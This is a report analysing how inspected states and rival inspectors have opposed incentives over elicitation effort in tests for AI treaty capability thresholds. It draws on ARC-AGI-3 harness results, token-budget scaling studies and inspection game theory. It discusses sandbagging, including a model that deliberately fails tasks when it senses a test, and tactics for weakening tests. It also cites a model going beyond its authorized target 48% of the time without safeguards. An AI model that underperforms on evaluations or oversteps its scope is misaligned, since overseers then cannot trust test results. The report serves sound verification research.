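# Opposed elicitation incentives between inspected and inspecting parties in AI agreements

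## Capability thresholds and how test results depend on elicitation

A capability threshold in an agreement between states is the test result at or above which an AI model counts as breaching the agreement. For example, states that worry about AI-assisted hacking or bioweapons could promise one another not to build models that reach a set score on tests of the relevant skills. One way for each state to check that the others keep the promise is to test their models. The weakness of this check is that a model's score depends on how hard and how skilfully the testers try to elicit its abilities, and the inspecting and inspected states want different things from the testers.

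The inspected party is the state whose model is being tested, together with the developer under its jurisdiction. A rival is another party to the agreement that tests the model, or influences the test, and may gain if a violation is found. An inspectorate is a body that tests on behalf of all the parties. In an agreement between the United States and China, each state would be the inspected party for its own models and the rival for the other's.

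The inspected party usually gains from a low score, and so from weak elicitation, while a rival that wants to allege a violation gains from aggressive elicitation. Researchers have written about how states could verify AI agreements and, separately, about how much test scores vary. They have published little on this conflict of interest, so most claims about it are inferences from related work.

### What elicitation consists of

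Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The testers choose the prompt, which can state only the task or add advice and worked examples. They decide whether the model gets tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code. They choose or write the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. They set a computing budget, which can change the score considerably, and they decide how many attempts the model gets and whether the best one counts. Testers with deeper access can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, for instance on tasks like those in the test.

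They also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them, so a test with the safeguards on may record a refusal where the skill exists. Developers themselves sometimes test without them. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that it began to release in September 2026, OpenAI gives a result for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards": in a test of whether a model stays within its assigned scope, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. (That test concerns conduct more than skill, but the same choice arises in both.)

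Elicitation effort is how much skill, time, computing and access testers put into eliciting a model's capabilities on a given test. Elicitation expertise is the people, know-how, tools and computing a state can draw on to elicit them well.

### One model on both sides of a line

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's account of tests run in September 2026, shows how far the choice of harness alone can move a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no explicit instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that humans can solve all of the games. It measures both whether a player finishes and how efficiently the player acts.

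ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model. It lets the model carry forward only those notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models: it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it applies compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can go on using its earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model reasons before it acts. These are the scores on the Semi-Private set of games, which ARC Prize keeps apart from the public ones, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

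| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

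ARC Prize leads with the best result in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different reasoning settings. With both at the max setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gap is nearly as large.

A hypothetical agreement might forbid any model that scores 80% or more on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying which harness to use. Skill at these games isn't dangerous and the threshold is invented, but the scores are real. Every Standard run scored below 80%, and every Provider Adapter run scored above it.

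The inspected party, here the United States with OpenAI, would report 62.7% and declare the model compliant, 17 points below the limit. It could use ARC Prize's argument that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and allows a like-for-like comparison across companies. It would add that a limit binding several states needs a measure that treats all their models alike.

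The rival would report 99.9% and allege a violation. It too could quote ARC Prize, which describes the Provider Adapter as a way to answer a separate question, which is how well a model performs with the context-management features its provider built for it. The rival would argue that any serious user would turn those features on, so a test without them understates the capability the agreement was meant to limit.

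Neither side would be lying. More testing of the same kind would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which test the agreement refers to.

In the table, the Provider Adapter runs scored higher and also cost less at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, they used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The difference came from knowing which features suit this model, and a developer knows that before anyone else does.

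OpenAI had made this case publicly a few weeks earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and the effect of the two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol solved all six levels of one game in OpenAI's own harness, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. A company selling a model has reason to complain when a test understates the model's capabilities, but under an agreement that penalised high scores, it would have reason not to disclose the two settings.

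People also quote scores without the conditions that produced them. After Astra's launch, a widely shared comparison set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW explains that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. A government alleging a treaty violation could make this kind of mismatched comparison on purpose.

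### Too little, too much and the intended effort

Whether 62.7% is too low or 99.9% too high depends on how much effort the parties to the agreement intended. Under-elicitation is testing that shows less capability than the intended effort would. Over-elicitation is testing that itself supplies part of the reported capability, or that goes beyond the intended effort. High effort alone is not over-elicitation, because an agreement may require testers to try everything.

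Even with full information, it can be hard to separate a model's performance from that of its tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which gave the model a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built a maze solver, then a combat solver, then a program to model the patrols. ARC Prize says that such results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter. A rival would answer that the testers supplied only an empty sandbox, in which the model wrote the solvers itself. Both descriptions are accurate, and an agreement would have to specify in advance whether a sandbox is part of the test.

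Testers miss a violation when they pass a model that breaches the agreement as intended, and raise a false alarm when they fail a model that does not. A model is in the disputed range if it passes with the elicitation effort the inspected party prefers but fails with the effort the rival prefers. With a threshold of 80% and an unspecified harness, GPT-6 Astra is in this range. It is impossible to say which error the testers would risk, because the agreement does not define the correct result.

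### A fixed reference protocol or maximal elicitation

An agreement could close that gap in two ways. One is a fixed reference protocol, a test whose prompts, tools, budget and scoring the parties agree on in advance and apply identically to every model. They might settle on 200 tasks with one prompt each, a code interpreter, five attempts, a limit of a million tokens per task and a scoring program that every party has a copy of. Anyone who repeats the test on the same model should get nearly the same result.

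ARC Prize's Standard harness comes close to this, and its results suggest how complete the specification has to be. Changing the reasoning setting alone moved Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have passed at medium effort and failed at high. The drafters also couldn't assume that a higher setting draws out more, because Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, the same range of settings moved the score by only about three points, so a detail that hardly matters in one harness can determine whether a model passes in another.

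Maximal elicitation is a test in which the testers may use any method they can find to raise the score. For example, an inspectorate might receive a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for three months, switch off the safeguards, fine-tune the model on related tasks, write a harness and report the best score it reached. The result depends heavily on who the testers are, and it is a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better team or a fourth month might have raised the score. It is still closer than a fixed test's result to measuring what the parties worry about, which is what somebody determined could do with the model.

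### Three requirements for tests between states

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes evaluations as a more direct measure of progress in AI capabilities than limits on computing. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. The report assumes that governments are well resourced and may try to cheat, and it sets three requirements for evaluations between states.

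A state could give testers a weaker model than the one it trained or uses, so the testers need proof that the models are identical. One method is to compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the tested model's weights and code at the time of the test and compare it with the hash of the model in use.

The test must also be secure for both sides. The developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator wants to protect its test questions, which would lose their value if the developer could train on them. Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that would run only code both sides have approved. They think authenticity and security are nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

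Finally, the test must be effective, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. The conflict over elicitation falls under this requirement. Even if the right copy of GPT-6 Astra were on a machine that Washington and Beijing both trusted completely, the two governments could still disagree by 36 points about its score.

Scher and Thiergart are much less hopeful about effectiveness. They describe it as a long-term scientific problem, and authenticity and security as mostly narrow technical ones. Evaluators may fail to elicit a model's highest capability because they lack resources or access, because nobody has found the right technique yet, or because the developer or the model deliberately underperforms. They add that it may be impossible to prove that elicitation was sufficient for sufficiently advanced systems. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, for a wider public, finds that as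 of 2026 capabilities still outpace evaluators' ability to test them.

Scher and Thiergart's list includes only elicitation failures that make the score too low, and omits the possibility that a rival pushes the score up. That is understandable in a report about catching cheats, but it leaves out half of the conflict, because a state that expects unfair accusations may refuse to let testers in at all.

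More effective evaluations can also be harder to secure. Scher and Thiergart note that effective evaluations may require fine-tuning or access to a model's internals, and that allowing such work in a sealed environment would make it substantially more complex to specify which code is approved. As a lower-tech alternative, they suggest inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust. It seems to follow, though they do not say so, that a fixed reference protocol is easier to secure than maximal elicitation, because two governments can read and approve a finished test program in advance, which they can hardly do for methods that the testers have yet to invent.

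### Where things stand in December 2026

A search of public reports up to December 2026 found no agreement in force between states that contains a capability threshold. The most relevant negotiations, between the United States and China, have so far concerned warnings and the exchange of information.

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue existed and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two leaders endorsed both the dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit later that month. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US,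 nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters.

Testing came up before the next summit, held in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would be much less than agreeing on a common test, and less still than agreeing on a limit on what a test may find. But knowing each other's methods could help the two governments write a fixed reference protocol. There is no known public confirmation that the exchange took place.

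The Shenzhen summit produced an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters beforehand that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

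Outside government, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. This avoids disputes over test scores, but training scale is a less direct measure of capability.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is the newest work on verification between the two countries. Shih, Song and colleagues examine how AI governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, so practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research and testing.

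The ARC-AGI-3 results give some idea of how specific a capability threshold must be for inspectors to check it. "GPT-6 Astra scores below 80%" is true of six of the twelve runs in the table, so inspectors could not check it as it stands. They could check "GPT-6 Astra scores below 80% on the Semi-Private games, in the Standard harness, at maximum reasoning effort", and it is true. But a state could honestly make that claim even though the same model scores 98.6% in a different harness.

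## The range of models on which the two parties would disagree

Two governments can honestly report different scores for the same model, and each has a reason to prefer the test behind its own figure. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The verdict depends on the score.
2. The score rises with elicitation effort.
3. A finding of violation costs the inspected party something and benefits the rival.
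4. Both parties can influence how much effort goes into the test.

If all four claims hold, the inspected party wants less elicitation effort than the rival does. No known publication sets out the argument in this form, so each claim needs checking. The claim about verdicts is true of any agreement with a capability threshold. Both parties have some influence over effort as long as the developer controls access to the model and the rival chooses the testers or can put pressure on them. The claim about costs and benefits usually holds, but a developer with a product to sell may want a high score. Several recent studies have measured whether scores rise with effort.

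The payoffs below are invented. They show what each party gains or loses from each verdict, depending on whether the model breaches the agreement as the parties intended it.

| The model | The verdict | Inspected party | Rival | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complies | pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| complies | violation (false alarm) | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| breaches | pass (missed violation) | +2 | −3 | −3 |
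| breaches | violation | −4 | −1 | −2 |

The inspected party does better with a pass, and the rival does better with a finding of violation, whether or not the model complies. Each can therefore decide what kind of test to ask for without knowing the truth about the model. The inspectorate prefers the correct verdict in both cases. Its column follows the order of preference that *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives to an arms-control authority, for which an undetected violation is the worst outcome and a false alarm is less bad.

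An honest state with a compliant model also stands to lose from aggressive testing, in this case two points. A state's resistance to such testing is therefore weak evidence that it is cheating.

### A simple model of score and effort

How many AI models the two parties would disagree about depends on how steeply scores climb with effort. For a rough calculation, effort can be the number of tokens that a model may use on each task, and each tenfold increase can add the same amount to the log-odds of success:

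logit(p) = a + b · log10(budget / 1M tokens)

p is the probability that the model solves a task, which is also its expected score. logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. a sets the model's score at a budget of 1M tokens, so a more capable model has a higher a, and b measures how much each tenfold increase in the budget helps. The logit keeps the score between 0 and 100%.

All the figures in this example are invented. The threshold is p = 50%, and b is 0.5 for every model. A model with a = −1 then scores 27% with 1M tokens per task, 38% with 10M, 50% with 100M and 62% with 1B.

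Suppose the inspected party tests at 1M tokens and the rival at 1B. At 1M tokens, a model passes if a is below 0. At 1B tokens, three tenfold steps higher, it fails if a + 1.5 is at least 0, that is, if a is at least −1.5. The two parties would therefore disagree on every model for which a is at least −1.5 but below 0.

If the parties intended a budget of 100M tokens, a model breaches the agreement when a is at least −1. The inspected party's test then passes models from −1 up to 0 that ought to fail, which are missed violations. The rival's test fails models from −1.5 up to −1 that ought to pass, which are false alarms. Five models illustrate the possibilities:

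| a | Score at 1M | Score at 100M (intended) | Score at 1B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 38% | both tests pass it, correctly |
| −1.25 | 22% | 44% | 56% | false alarm at 1B |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 62% | missed violation at 1M |
| −0.5 | 38% | 62% | 73% | missed violation at 1M |
| 0.25 | 56% | 78% | 85% | both tests fail it, correctly |

The width of the disputed range is b multiplied by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, which here is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Moving the threshold does not narrow the range. A threshold of 70% would shift the dispute to more capable models, but the disputed values of a would span the same width. The intended budget determines only how the range divides into missed violations and false alarms.

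States that knew which test would count could also develop models up to its limit. The written threshold is 50% in both tests, but the 1M test would allow any model with *a* below 0, and the best of these would score almost 73% at the intended budget. The 1B test would allow only models with *a* below −1.5, which score less than 38% at the intended budget.

Random error in the test is small compared with the effect of the token budget. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. Going from 1M to 1B tokens moves the score of the model with a = −1 by 35 points, seven times as much. Near the threshold, a 5-point error has about the same effect as changing the budget by a factor of 2.5. Testers can reduce random error to 2.5 points with 400 tasks and half a point with 10,000, but the 35-point difference would remain. An ordinary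 confidence interval around a score covers only random error, so two governments could publish narrow intervals that don't overlap even if both did their statistics correctly.

Effort includes the harness as well as tokens. A better harness can change a itself, sometimes improving results by far more than any realistic token budget could. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. With a harness from a later project, Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts. With b at 0.5, testers would need nearly 50 million times as many tokens to get from 5% to 71% by increasing the token budget alone.

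Barnett and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, conclude that any such score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Their *Declare and Justify* (2024) counts adequate elicitation among the assumptions that developers should have to justify before anyone treats a low score as reassuring. A lower bound helps a rival, since a model that has solved 62% of the tasks can plainly solve them, but it leaves open whether the parties meant to forbid a model that needs 1B tokens per task to do so.

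### How far the measured curves keep rising

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the clearest measurements. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50M tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens.

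AISI illustrates the consequence with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2M tokens and might reach 30% at 50M, which could take it across a threshold for dangerous capability. These figures imply a b of about 1.5, three times the value in the example above. If that slope held from 1M to 1B tokens, the disputed range would include models that score as low as 1% at the lower budget. Two illustrative points are weak support for extrapolating that far, but they suggest that a b of 0.5 isn't exaggerated for hacking tasks.

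Other kinds of task give different curves. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests with much larger budgets than usual and added AISI's earlier data on two cyber tests. They counted a curve as still rising if the score rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured from half the largest budget to the full amount.

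| Test | Budgets compared | Average gain | Still rising at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 points | mostly, for the later models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 points | one or two of six models |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 points | all six models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 points | mixed |
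| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 points | no |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | up to 50M | | all ten models |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack in 32 steps) | up to 100M | | three of five models |

FrontierMath scores rose by almost 12 points with a tenfold increase in budget, close to the 11-point gain between 1M and 10M in the invented example. But the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence that budget matters little there, because the larger budget was only about a third bigger than the usual one. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. For a threshold on HealthBench, b would therefore be close to zero, and the two parties could choose different budgets above that level and still get nearly the same score. McFadyen and colleagues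 caution that a flat curve describes their set-up and that another harness might still produce higher scores.

Part of the rise comes from the scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and scored only the best one, so using more tokens could never lower a score. In a separate analysis of the runs without feedback, they counted only the first or the last answer, and most success rates fell. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models replaced a good answer with a worse one. If a protocol accepts only a single final answer, extra effort might sometimes lower the score, and the inspected party, rather than the inspecting party, would then ask for more of it.

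Feedback also affects how much a model gains from a larger budget. In half of the runs on the five main tests, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, the gain was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra tokens.

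AISI has also expressed the effect of a budget as a change in time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates that raising the budget from 2.5M to 50M tokens increased the horizon of the best models then available on its hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If an agreement had forbidden a horizon of 8 hours or more, those models would have passed at 2.5M tokens and failed at 50M. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons measured at 2.5M tokens doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a state could have kept improving its models for more than nine months before they failed the low-budget test.

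The same study suggests why the curves rise so smoothly. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in step with the time a human needs, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Each increase in the budget therefore lets a model complete slightly longer tasks. AISI has checked this only for hacking and software tasks, where individual results vary a good deal. If it holds more widely, a threshold for week-long work would be nearly meaningless with a budget of 1M tokens, because every model would run out of tokens before finishing.

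Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5M tokens to about 4 hours at 50M, and the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. In the formula, b has been growing along with a. If b doubled from 0.5 to 1, the disputed range between budgets of 1M and 1B tokens would double in width and would include models that score only 5% at 1M tokens. Two governments that chose their budgets a few years ago and kept to them could disagree about many more models than they expected.

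McFadyen and colleagues found that the newest model tested on The Last Ones, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, stopped improving within 100M tokens, after completing most of the steps. AISI had earlier reported that an older version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100M tokens.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for slowing more directly in *When Agents Slow Down*. They gave four AI agents up to 100M tokens per session on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. Since the problems' scores have different units, they compared solutions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. An agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because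 the best of ten attempts beats a single new attempt ten times out of eleven.

All four agents kept improving up to 100M tokens. Several at first improved faster than independent attempts would have, but in the pooled results all four were improving more slowly than that at the largest budgets. Liu and colleagues also found that performance depends on how a budget is divided. On a packing puzzle, three parallel sessions that shared 100M tokens beat one long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Two governments that agreed on a budget of 100M tokens could therefore still disagree about how to divide it.

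None of these curves reaches the rival's 1B tokens, so the last tenfold step in the example goes beyond the measurements. A state could afford that step. AISI's attempts at a limit of 50M tokens cost around $10 each on average and never more than $60. If the cost rose in proportion to the limit, a test of 100 tasks at 1B tokens would cost about $20,000.

A low token budget can have an innocent purpose. AISI caps its time-horizon tests at 2.5M tokens and acknowledges that the cap artificially lowers success rates. Without the cap, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, and the cap also makes models comparable. An inspected party that preferred a 2.5M-token budget could cite a respected testing body in support.

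### Inspection games

Since the early 1960s, game theorists have studied conflicts between inspectors and the states they inspect. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The inspector has to spread these inspections unpredictably, because a state that could foresee them would cheat at another time.

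*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives general formulas for games of this kind. A simple example has two periods and one inspection. The inspected party gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. The inspector should use the inspection in the first period with probability one third and otherwise keep it for the second. The inspected party then expects to gain one third whether it cheats at once or waits and cheats only if the inspection has been used, so it cannot do better by changing when it cheats.

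Michael Maschler proposed in 1966 that if the inspector can commit publicly to these odds, the inspected party does best to obey the rules for as long as an inspection remains. Von Stengel develops this idea further. The inspector gains from this "inspector leadership" without more inspections.

In these games an inspector who looks at the right time always catches the violation and never accuses an innocent party. Tests of AI models are less reliable. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the general problem as an extension of a statistical test, in which the inspector must decide from uncertain data whether a violation has occurred. It becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

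Avenhaus works out when such a test deters cheating. Let α be the probability of a false alarm when the state complies and β the probability of a missed violation when it does not. Let F be the cost to the inspected party of a false alarm, P its penalty for a detected violation and G its gain from an undetected one. Complying is worth −Fα on average, and cheating is worth −P(1 − β) + Gβ. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

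β < (P − Fα) / (P + G)

In the payoff table, F is 2, P is 4 and G is 2. If testers falsely accuse 10% of compliant models, they can miss up to 63% of violations and still deter cheating. That limit falls to 50% if they falsely accuse half of compliant models, because complying becomes less attractive.

False alarms also harm the inspectorate. If it expected a state to comply, it would rather not test at all, since a test could only produce a false alarm. But without tests, the state would be free to cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspectorate again makes a commitment. It always tests, and it credibly announces its false-alarm rate in advance. Its best choice is the lowest rate at which the state no longer gains by cheating, and the state then complies. The inspectorate therefore deliberately accepts some false alarms to deter cheating.

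This suggests that an AI inspectorate should announce its elicitation effort before it tests, because the choice of budget affects both kinds of error. Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms both sides, which seems reasonable when the inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. But when the inspector is a rival, as in the payoff table, a false alarm gives it a point. A rival free to set the false-alarm rate would do best to fail every model. The inspected party would still comply, since −2 is better than −4, and the rival would gain a point each time. Only the risk that the inspected party leaves the agreement would stop the rival, and Avenhaus's game doesn't include that option.

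The games also treat effort differently. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study based on nuclear inspections, assumes that more resources raise the probability of detecting a violation and examines how to divide them between two states. A state either has or hasn't diverted plutonium before the inspectors arrive, and more effort only makes them more likely to find out. Adding tasks to an AI test has a similar effect, because it reduces random error and therefore both kinds of mistake.

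Elicitation effort works more like a change in the threshold. In the worked example, raising the budget from 1M to 100M tokens removes missed violations, and raising it further to 1B adds only false alarms. An inspectorate can't find the right budget by working harder or by solving Avenhaus's inequality, because α and β are both defined relative to an intended level of effort, which the parties have to agree on first.

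## Why and how an inspected party keeps elicitation weak

A state gains from a weak test of its model even if it has nothing to hide. A pass would let the developer keep training and selling the model and would spare its government any penalty. A weak test, in which inspectors never fine-tune the model or look inside it, also teaches them little about how the developer built it. This matters to a state that regards the inspectors as agents of its main competitor.

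Developers already face a similar incentive under domestic rules. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) argues that they have reason to understate their models' capabilities to avoid deployment restrictions, and that this incentive grows as the models improve. The usual term for this is sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the developer or the model initiates it.

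An agreement between states would probably make the incentive stronger. A government that regulates its own developers wants to know the true score. But if a rival could use that score against it, the same government might help the developer keep it low.

### Ordinary ways to weaken a test

The inspected party can get most of what it wants without lying, by negotiating a weak test beforehand. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the access that AI companies give to outside testers. The paper is not about treaties, but treaty inspectors would have to bargain over the same kinds of access.

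One way an inspected party can keep elicitation weak is to give testers little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues report that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build a harness suited to the model or re-run failed tests. An inspected party that offered one week could truthfully say this was normal in the industry.

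An inspected party can also keep elicitation weak by limiting the depth of access. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the chance to fine-tune it on the testers' own data, and white-box access opens the internals completely. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their result depends heavily on which elicitation techniques they use. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access might let testers work out details of the model's design or, in extreme cases, recover its weights. A government would take that risk more seriously if the testers came from a rival state.

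The developer can also offer an earlier version of the model. This may happen innocently, because a model can change substantially during a test of 20 business days, so the released version may differ from the one tested. Comparing hashes would reveal the difference, but the agreement would still have to specify which version counts. If it covered only models in public use, a developer could submit the required model while keeping a stronger one in-house.

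The easiest way to keep elicitation weak is to withhold information about which methods work. Charnock and colleagues list the design of a developer's harness among the details that only the most open companies would share. Inspectors might have to discover settings like the two that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score for themselves, and they would struggle to show that the developer had known about them.

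These restrictions reinforce one another. Testers gain little from permission to fine-tune if they have only a week to use it, and they gain less from a month of testing if they may only send prompts.

### Testing before and after safeguards

The inspected party's remaining way to keep elicitation weak is to leave the safeguards on, and the effect can be large. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published through the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test for dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards. The paper includes a case study of four models.

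Bowen and colleagues first asked the models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, worded so that they wouldn't trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and the other three models each complied with less than 15%.

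Under illustrative limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance with dangerous requests, o1 is over the first limit and well below the second. If an agreement set a threshold for "dangerous chemistry" without mentioning safeguards, governments would dispute whether o1 crossed it. The developer's government would cite the model's refusals, and a rival would cite its knowledge.

Bowen and colleagues want models tested without safeguards because attackers may get round the safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, fine-tune them away or steal the weights. Between states there is a simpler reason, though it is an inference and not part of their argument. A government that controls a model can usually have the safeguards removed whenever it likes, so the refusals a foreign inspector records are very little evidence of what that government's own hackers could do with the model. Refusals would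 matter more under an agreement meant to keep dangerous skills from the public, and that agreement would need tests both with and without safeguards.

An inspected party could object that giving testers a model without safeguards is dangerous, and Charnock and colleagues agree that a malicious tester could misuse one. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to refuse, however, because testers can send prompts to the model without seeing anything inside it. Charnock and colleagues therefore classify this as black-box access.

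Bowen and colleagues surveyed testing practice in July 2025 and found that OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had reported only tests before safeguards, Google had reported only tests after them, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government AI security institutes access to versions without safeguards. The researchers had no such access themselves, so they used the harmlessly worded questions instead.

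### Three explanations for one low score

Suppose that an agreement sets a threshold of 50% on a set of hacking tasks and intends a budget of 100M tokens per task. One of the invented models in the previous section scores 38% with 1M tokens and 62% with 100M, so it breaches the agreement. The inspectors report 38%. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- **Honest lack of effort.** The developer has never tried more than 1M tokens and sincerely told the inspectors that this was enough.
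- **Deliberate under-elicitation.** The developer's engineers measured 62% last month, and its negotiators then insisted on 1M tokens, citing the cost.
- **Underperformance by the model.** The developer and the inspectors both used 100M tokens, but the model responded to signs that it was being tested by failing tasks it could have solved.

No known study compares these cases side by side. The results below are what one would expect from the example:

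| What outsiders could check | Honest lack of effort | Deliberate under-elicitation | Underperformance by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| score if inspectors allow 100M tokens | 62% | 62% | may stay at 38% |
| score if inspectors also disguise the test as ordinary work | 62% | 62% | may rise to 62% |
| highest score in the developer's own files | 38% | 62% | probably 38% |

An honest developer and a deceptive one differ only in what their files contain, and outsiders can't read those files without the developer's help or a leak. A request for a short, inexpensive test with limited access proves little, since an honest developer might make it too. Inspectors can therefore show that a test was too weak much more easily than they can show why.

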